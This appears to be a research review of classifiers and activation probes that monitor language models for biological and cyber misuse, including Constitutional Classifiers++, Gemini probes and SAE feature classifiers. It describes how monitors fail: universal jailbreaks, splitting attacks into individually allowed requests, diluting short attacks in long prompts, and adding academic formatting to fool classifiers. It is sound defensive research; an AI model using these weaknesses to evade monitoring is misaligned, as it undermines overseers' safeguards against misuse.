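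OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. For the model's larger versions, Sol and Terra, an activation classifier and an older type of topic classifier both check whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If either flags it, a language model trained to reason about safety decides whether to block the reply. Accepting a flag from either classifier catches more harmful conversations but also gives the language model more false alarms to review.

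On deliberately difficult examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. In every round of testing before launch, the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different cyber requests. Its testers had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested each successive version of their system on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers tried to find one jailbreak that worked on eight target questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

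| System | Computation (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

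#### How the probe works

The probe reads the activations of every layer, joined into one long vector h_t for each token. It computes a raw score for the token and averages it with the scores of the 15 tokens before it:

s̄_t = (1/16) × Σ (w · h_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to 15

Averaging scores over 16 tokens reduces false alarms from single tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so the probe still rates the text as probably harmless. During deployment, the probe uses a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

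The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it has ended. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would label the shared passage harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push its probability of harm towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss:

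L = Σ_t α_t × ℓ(y, σ(s̄_t)), where α_t = exp(s̄_t) / Σ_u exp(s̄_u)

Here y is the label of the exchange and ℓ is the logistic-regression loss. The weights α_t add to 1 and are largest where the score is highest. If a harmful exchange has one position that scores −4 and another that scores 3, the first gets only about 0.1% of the weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening low scores with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a mistaken score of 3 gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty. This suits a monitor that runs during a reply, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the reply.

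On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The probe also did better when it used all layers than when it used fewer. The all-layer version missed about 1.4% of attacks when the researchers set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

At that threshold, the probe beat a text classifier about a third the size of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost matched one based on Haiku 4.5 itself. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a false-positive rate measured on general conversations can understate how often a probe wrongly flags biologists' requests.

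#### The combined system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

The researchers evaluated this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the classifier received.

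The original 2025 system refused 0.38% of traffic, and most of the reduction in refusals since then did not come from the probe. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073%, and both systems based on exchange classifiers alone refused slightly less than the final one. These figures come from different periods of traffic, so small differences between them may mean little.

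The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Screening with a small text classifier, together with newer models and more efficient software, reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Switching to the probe and the combined score reduced it by another factor of about 8. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the original system added 23.7%.

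The final system also performed best in red-teaming. In about 1,700 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

Per query, red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the final system less than a third as often as in the original design. But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally secure and each query had the same independent chance of finding a vulnerability, the final system would still have had one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds.

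A reward programme can also miss jailbreaks. No one in the programme found a jailbreak that got the system with two text classifiers to answer all eight questions in detail, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Why different errors make a combination stronger

Suppose that a probe and a text classifier each flag an exchange when its raw score is above 2. They score four exchanges as follows:

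| Exchange | Probe | Text classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmless C | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Harmless D | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Each monitor alone misses one of the two harmful exchanges and flags one of the two harmless ones. Averaging their scores catches both harmful exchanges and flags neither harmless one. If the text classifier had given the same scores as the probe, the average would have repeated the probe's mistakes.

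Real monitors fall between these extremes. Suppose both monitors score harmful exchanges four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, with normally distributed errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, either alone catches 82% of harmful exchanges. Averaging their scores raises this to 84% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, to 94% if the correlation is 0.5, and to more than 99% if the errors are independent. A second monitor that makes nearly the same mistakes is therefore hardly worth running, even if it is as accurate as the first.

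Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this pattern in their red-teaming data when they measured how similarly each pair of monitors ranked the attacks. The probe and the Haiku-based text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the probe takes far less compute than a second text classifier.

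The fall in successful attacks is better evidence that the probe adds something than its low agreement with the other monitors, because a monitor that gave random scores would also disagree with them. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to report results, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

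The monitors' different errors may also explain why, in a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, screening requests with a weaker monitor sometimes gave slightly better results than using the strongest classifier on everything. The researchers suggest that the screen removed many of the strong classifier's false alarms but few of its correct flags. They warn that this gain on fixed test data may disappear if attackers can learn to avoid the screen.

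### Could SAE features take the probe's place?

Neither Anthropic study tested SAE features. Both mention earlier feature classifiers only as related work, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that such classifiers have difficulty beating linear probes. Alfano and colleagues list the designs of several recent probes, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini team, and none takes SAE features as input.

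As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a feature classifier with a text classifier on biological requests, or combined the two. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested their feature classifiers alone. The closest comparison is Goodfire's work on personal data, where a small text model did at least as well as the feature classifier.

Monitors on internal activity add little computation, because a finished monitor computes only the features it uses. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small feature classifiers alongside a language model, which slowed its output by only 2% to 3%. Each classifier was a short logical rule, such as "feature A fires and feature B does not".

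A bigger problem is that an SAE usually covers only one layer, whereas Anthropic's probe improved as it read more layers. Reading several layers also helped Spanioli and David. Across 24 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, their rules used about four features each and averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that used all 16,000 features of one layer at the last token. When the rules were limited to the same layer and token, they trailed the classifier by 7.6 percentage points. A developer who wants to choose features from every layer needs a trained SAE for each.

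Max-pooling would also need changes, because a feature's highest strength so far never falls. A harmful request would keep the score high even after the model had refused and the conversation had moved on. A running average of token scores, like the one in Anthropic's probe, falls again when the evidence of harm stops.

Sparse-autoencoder features are computed from the same activations that a linear probe reads, so they might differ from a text classifier in the same ways a probe does. For the same reason, they might add little to a system that already has a probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues found on other tasks. To test this directly, researchers could add a feature classifier to Anthropic's combination, keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and count how many more attacks the system stops.

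## What is known about detecting cyber misuse?

Most published evidence on detecting cyber misuse concerns probes on raw activations. Google DeepMind compared several probe designs on Gemini, and Anthropic uses a probe to screen requests to Claude. A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no test of SAE features on requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers have used SAE features to find faulty code, which is a different task from detecting misuse.

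### Why cyber requests are harder to label

Some biological requests are harmful whoever makes them, since almost nobody has a legitimate reason to want working instructions for a weapon. Cybersecurity has fewer clear cases, because defenders need much of the same code as attackers to test their own systems.

Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.)

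| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

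Whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier can rarely determine either from a request, and an attacker can claim to have permission. Part of the solution is therefore to verify users separately from the classifier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives verified security professionals fewer interruptions, and has had three levels of access since October 2026.

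The right label can also change while the request stays the same. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find it and high-risk otherwise, so a request can go from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a new model. Policies also change, and a classifier trained under an earlier policy would need new labels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

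Agents also make misuse harder to detect because they can spread an attack over a long session. Anthropic (2026) describes a shift in real cyber operations from using Claude as an assistant to using it as an orchestrator. Each step of such an operation may look harmless. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches of the safeguards. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, so a monitor that judged each request separately would have correctly allowed them all.

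### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from halfway through the model. They trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Security experts labelled the short attacks, as well as harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as questions about how a famous breach happened.

The tests also included multi-turn conversations that became malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. To make long prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. A probe trained on short prompts therefore had to find a brief request in a large amount of ordinary code.

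#### Why long inputs cause errors

When a linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, a short attack in a long prompt has little effect on the average. In the Gemini study, this kind of probe missed 99% of the long prompts that contained a short attack.

An attention probe can give the attack more weight, but its weights must add up to 1. Suppose one revealing token has a raw weight of e^8, or about 2,981, and every other token has a raw weight of 1. The revealing token gets 94% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt, but 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. This contradicts their statement that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

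Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but as with max-pooled features, every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 per token and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 99.99% chance. Keeping the rate at 0.1% for 900,000 tokens would require a per-token probability of about 1 in 900 million. Real tokens are not independent, and a repeated piece of code may cause the same mistake many times in one prompt, so false alarms tend to cluster in fewer prompts than this calculation suggests.

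#### The new designs

The new probes first pass each activation h_t through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector y_t. The MultiMax probe then has several learned directions v_k, called heads. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k · y_t)

Harmless text can't dilute this score, but the probe is still exposed to the false-alarm problem.

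The researchers selected a compromise for further experiments, the "max of rolling means" attention probe. It takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens:

m_t = Σ_j w_j (v · y_j) / Σ_j w_j, for j = t − 9 to t

Here w_j = exp(q · y_j), where q is a learned vector that determines how much weight each token gets. The score is the highest m_t in the prompt. The revealing token from the earlier example now shares its window with only nine others, so it gets 99.7% of the weight there, however long the prompt is.

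Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The system tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones similar to MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and lowest values across the tokens.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless short lookalikes flagged | Short attacks missed |
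|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 15.3% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
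| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

An ordinary attention probe also did well when trained on long prompts, but the activations of such prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much. The new designs achieved similar results with short training texts.

MultiMax also provides the closest evidence on how a max-pooled feature classifier might behave on long inputs. Both take the highest value of each of several directions over the whole text and add up the results, but the labels determine MultiMax's directions, whereas SAE feature directions are fixed in advance. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. A feature classifier might also flag harmless long prompts, and calculating feature strengths over short windows might help, but the study did not test features.

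#### How good are these error rates?

The rolling-means probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The comparison on harmless multi-turn conversations is less reliable because the error rates are multiples of about 1.64 percentage points, which suggests a test set of only about 61 conversations.

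The rolling-means probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, or 7,000 per million, which is too many for automatic blocking. The researchers had chosen thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Under an earlier weighting of 50 times, the false-positive rate was 0.21%, but the probe missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

#### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

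Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further. The combined system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. Flash classifies the prompts in between. This differs from Anthropic's two-stage screening, in which the probe's score alone doesn't block a request.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, Flash handled 8% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Attacks that the probe confidently classifies as harmless never reach Flash.

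Google has since deployed misuse probes in versions of Gemini available to users, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They measured error rates on test sets rather than production traffic. They also studied only prompts, so their results don't show how much Gemini's replies could help a probe detect misuse.

### What Anthropic's deployed monitors show

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to detect cyber misuse while Claude generates its responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage design for cyber misuse, with a probe followed by a text classifier. Anthropic also uses this design for biological weapons. The training data give extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

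The system flagged 407 of 410 sessions in ExploitBench, a test in which models try to write exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, in sessions of up to 300 turns. The system therefore caught nearly all of this obvious exploit work, but a model might make some useful progress before the flag. The test doesn't measure how often the system interrupts defenders, because every session involved writing an exploit.

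Stricter detection can produce more false positives. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in June 2026 Anthropic introduced a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

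By September, Anthropic had reduced how many defensive coding tasks its system blocked. In a sample of cyber-related traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5, though more than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also flagged essentially all the examples in Anthropic's test of harmful categories. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

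Neither system card mentions SAE features in its description of the cyber monitor. The September card refers elsewhere to "monitoring linear probes". OpenAI's activation classifier for GPT-5.6 also covers cybersecurity, but its published results don't show what SAE features would add.

### Features that find faulty code

A feature that detects insecure code won't necessarily detect requests for help with an attack. The vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could fire on a harmless request, such as when a developer submits a vulnerable function and asks for help fixing it. It could also stay inactive when someone asks for ransomware, because the code they want may be well written and have no flaws.

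In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to distinguish faulty Java functions from corrected versions. The random forests used features from existing SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

| Dataset | Faulty functions | Best reported F1 with features |
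|---|---|---|
| GitHub Bug-Java | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, with artificial bugs | 162 | 0.67 |

These scores look better than they are, because half of the functions in each dataset are faulty. A classifier that flagged every function would have a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The best feature classifier on HumanEval had the same F1. The score of 0.89 comes from a test set of about 36 functions, so classifying a few of them differently could change it noticeably.

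The feature classifiers did better than text models fine-tuned on the same data. But the GitHub dataset left only about 144 functions for fine-tuning, which is very few for a model with more than 100 million parameters. Melo and colleagues don't describe a baseline that uses a probe on raw activations, so the results don't show whether the SAE was useful.

Their method of choosing features also has a weakness, because it averages the absolute difference between the faulty and corrected versions of each function. If correcting one function raises a feature by 5 and correcting another lowers it by 5, the feature scores 5, even though the direction of the change doesn't indicate which version is faulty. A feature that is always higher by 1 in the faulty version scores only 1. Taking the average first and then the absolute value would give the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score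 of 1.

Many of the bugs also have little to do with security. In one example, the faulty function adds an unnecessary slash to a database address. Finding such mistakes is weak evidence that features can detect vulnerabilities, let alone malicious intent.

A general-purpose SAE may lack features for rare concepts. *SAGE* (2026), which uses an SAE to find vulnerabilities in code, adds that signs of a vulnerability are also faint compared with signs of syntax. If a signal makes up 1% of an activation's squared size and appears on one token in 10,000, leaving it out adds only about one millionth to the relative reconstruction error. An SAE could leave out faint signs of malicious intent with just as little added error.

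### What a fair test of features would need

A fair test would use requests that security experts had labelled under a written policy. It would include all four of Anthropic's categories and ordinary coding requests. Where the correct label depends on authorisation, every monitor should receive the same evidence of it. Otherwise the test would partly measure how well monitors guess whether the user is authorised. The training and test requests should come from different sources, preferably including real users.

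Researchers should compare the feature classifier with a linear probe and with a probe designed for long inputs, such as the rolling-means probe. They should use the same model, layer and labels for all three, and tune each equally carefully. At least one SAE should have code and chat conversations in its training data, because a poor result from a general-purpose SAE might be due only to its particular dictionary of features.

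The test also needs enough harmless requests to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, and a separate set of defensive requests to show whether security professionals trigger most of the false alarms. It needs many attacks too, because with only 100, the difference between catching 80% and 85% is five requests, which could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the test should include long agent sessions, both harmful and harmless, and record how much of an attack the agent completes before the first flag. It should also include the feature classifier and the best probe combined, since features might help catch attacks earlier even if they did worse than the probe on their own.

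## Can people use the features to find a monitor's mistakes?

Researchers have used features to find mistakes in at least two classifiers for harmful requests. In both cases, they read the texts that activated influential features and found that formatting in the training data revealed the label. However, plain probes can expose some of the same flaws, and removing a bad feature doesn't necessarily improve the monitor.

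### What a person can inspect

A feature classifier adds up contributions, so a person can take its score apart. Each feature contributes β_i u_i, its weight times its strength. Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*, the February 2026 study of classifiers for malicious prompts, gives an example. The prompt used a role-play, written in English, to ask for restricted chemical information. The classifier gave it a probability of 0.896 of being malicious, and these features contributed most:

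| Feature label | Weight | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |

Four of these features make sense for this prompt, but the third feature doesn't, so a reviewer would know to check what else makes it fire. A linear probe offers no such breakdown, because the individual numbers in an activation have no clear meaning.

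### The academic-formatting feature

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues inspected the features their bioweapons classifier used. When they trained it on synthetic prompts, they often saw a large negative weight on a feature that fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a word limit or italic headings. The weight made the classifier more likely to label prompts with such instructions harmless, even though formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

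To see why the classifier used the academic-formatting feature, the researchers counted how often it fired in each dataset. In three synthetic sets, it fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. If the feature fires on 20 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the harmless ones in a hypothetical set of 500 each, a prompt with academic formatting is five times as likely to be harmless as harmful. A classifier can then raise its accuracy on this set by treating the formatting as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

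The researchers then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Its performance fell on all but two of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the prompts written by people.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes whether an attribute predicts the label in the data from whether the trained classifier relies on it. Here, the counts show that the feature predicts the label, and its large weight suggests that the classifier relied on it. The lower scores after retraining show that other features couldn't fully replace it. The lower scores also show that several test sets shared the flaw, so high scores on them came partly from recognising formatting.

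Removing the academic-formatting feature did not improve results on human-written prompts, so this shortcut doesn't explain why features did worse than raw activations on those prompts. The lack of improvement is harder to interpret. People may rarely ask for academic formatting, in which case the feature hardly affected the scores, or the feature may have helped on some prompts and hurt on others.

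The shortcut is also unsafe even if the average doesn't change, because an attacker could add academic formatting on purpose. When the researchers tried this, it fooled the classifier trained on raw activations as well, so inspecting features had helped them find a flaw in a monitor that doesn't use features.

### The question-mark feature

Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in an early version of their experiment on harmful intent. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A classifier could have scored well by treating questions as harmless, and would then have missed a harmful request phrased as a question.

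The team doubts it would have noticed this formatting difference using linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand, though it thinks other methods might have worked given more time. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the classifiers, so the features may have contributed to the linear probe's success on unfamiliar jailbreaks, even though the probe outperformed them.

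Since the flaw was in the data, an auditor doesn't need an SAE for the model that will run the monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with a model such as Gemma 2, which has public SAEs, before training a probe on a larger model. A company could then audit its data without training its own SAE, and the deployed monitor wouldn't compute any features.

### Plain probes can find the same flaws

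Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation shortcut in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers used only the last token, and the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

They then showed that they could have found this without an SAE. A linear probe can score any token, even in text unrelated to its task, so they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The highest scores were also on punctuation.

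Features and probes also both revealed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but it was less accurate on them than the single feature, though the two were about equally accurate overall. This is probably because the SAE learned the feature without labels, so wrong labels couldn't distort it. That could matter for cyber misuse, where people often disagree about the right label.

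A probe also has only one direction, so its highest-scoring texts tend to show its strongest cue and may hide weaker ones. If a probe relied heavily on question marks and slightly on closing brackets, a reader might notice only the question marks. With a feature classifier, the reader can see the two listed separately. Public sites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels for many features, which saves some of the work.

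Sam Marks says that reading a probe's top-scoring texts is arguably an interpretability technique too. In his view, the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to other ways of looking inside a model. But *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple classifiers based on short word sequences, which don't look inside the model at all, performed about as well as probes at detecting malicious prompts. Controlled experiments in the paper, including some on datasets with the harmful meaning removed, confirmed that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction rather than harmfulness. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues think that word counts are easy to interpret but miss more abstract patterns. Academic formatting may be one of these, since people can ask for it in many different words.

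Features have a clearer advantage when nobody has a label to start from. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3, looking for features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the replies. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts were associated with a feature for "hope" in the replies, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". After training, the model used the phrase too, including on some coding problems. A linear probe could not have started this search, because someone must first choose what it should predict.

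### Shortcuts that identify the dataset

The formatting and question-mark features stood out because their labels seemed unrelated to the task. Some shortcuts have plausible labels, so a reader would need another way to spot them. Fomin looked for features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset.

He combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in emails or web tools, but had no separate category for biological or cyber misuse. Most were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A classifier trained on SAE features identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, and one trained on raw activations did so 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

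The usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset. Fomin instead held back one whole dataset, trained on the others, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression on raw activations:

| Model | Usual test | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
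| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a benign prompt outscored a malicious one rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. Some of this increase may come from the way Fomin calculated the AUROC, which pools scores from classifiers that were trained on different data and may not share a scale. But accuracy also varied greatly between datasets of the same kind. With Llama, the classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and only 43% of those in HarmBench.

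To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight stays near 1.9 when most datasets are removed one at a time, but removing one particular dataset lowers it to 0.3. Its retention, r_j, is then 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

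Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple comparison of firing rates would not have exposed them. A relevant feature can also have low retention. For example, if only one dataset contained requests about toxins, a good toxin feature would lose much of its weight when that dataset was left out. When retention is low, someone still has to read the texts on which the feature fires and judge whether it is relevant.

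Removing the shortcuts did little to fix the classifier. On Llama, removing all 14 changed the average AUROC from 0.867 to 0.866, and on Gemma, removing the 22 raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin thinks that other features compensated, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests. Kantamneni and colleagues had slightly more success when they asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks with shifted data, far less than the shift had lowered it. On a third task, the classifier seemed to need all eight features.

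If the flaw is in the data, changing the data is a more direct remedy. Once Smith and colleagues had removed the formatting differences, no combination of features could reintroduce them. But this requires either knowing how to remove the pattern from the text or collecting examples where it doesn't hold. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where neither is possible, because people can use it to remove a known shortcut from a classifier without labelled data that isolates the shortcut. Another participant in the same discussion doubts that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

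### What a feature's label leaves out

People usually label a feature by reading texts on which it fires. These texts don't show how often it fails to fire when its concept is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 short texts on which a feature fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

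Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain these failures. People who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

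These numbers imply that about 94% of the readable features fired on more than half of the similar texts, which is fairly reassuring. But misuse features may well do worse, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and a feature for a specialised biological technique could easily be that rare. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so a developer who chooses a larger dictionary to get more specific features may find them less reliable.

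Low sensitivity can make a shortcut look smaller than it is. If the academic-formatting feature had fired on only half of the prompts with that formatting, the true share of such prompts in the synthetic data would have been 20% to 30%. The researchers would also have learned little about the missed prompts by removing the feature. The data may still contain a shortcut even if no suspicious feature is among those with the largest weights, because the dictionary may represent the shortcut badly or not at all.

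Labels can also be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that label would have discarded an accurate feature.

### How many features can a person read?

Tillman and Mossing's classifiers used 1,000 features each. At two minutes per feature, a person would need more than 33 hours to read the examples for one classifier's features, and would still have to work out how the features combine.

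A short list of the largest contributions can also mislead, because it can leave out nearly everything that counted against a flag. In Fomin's role-play example, the ten largest contributions add up to about 59.7, but the probability of 0.896 corresponds to a total score of only about 2.2. The remaining features and the bias must therefore have subtracted about 57.5.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a classifier for detecting AI-written text that avoids these problems. They had a language model label each feature, then tested whether the label was good enough to predict how strongly the feature fired on other texts. They kept only features that passed, and chose an L1 penalty that left 30 to 100 active features in a typical document, few enough for a person to read.

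On one set of unfamiliar texts, the classifier caught 89% of AI-written documents at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 53% for a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Restricting it to well-labelled features did not reduce detection when the SAEs had received further training on text from the task. With the original SAEs, the same restriction cut detection from 82% to 61%. The main comparison did not include a linear probe on the same activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAE was responsible for the advantage over the fine-tuned model.

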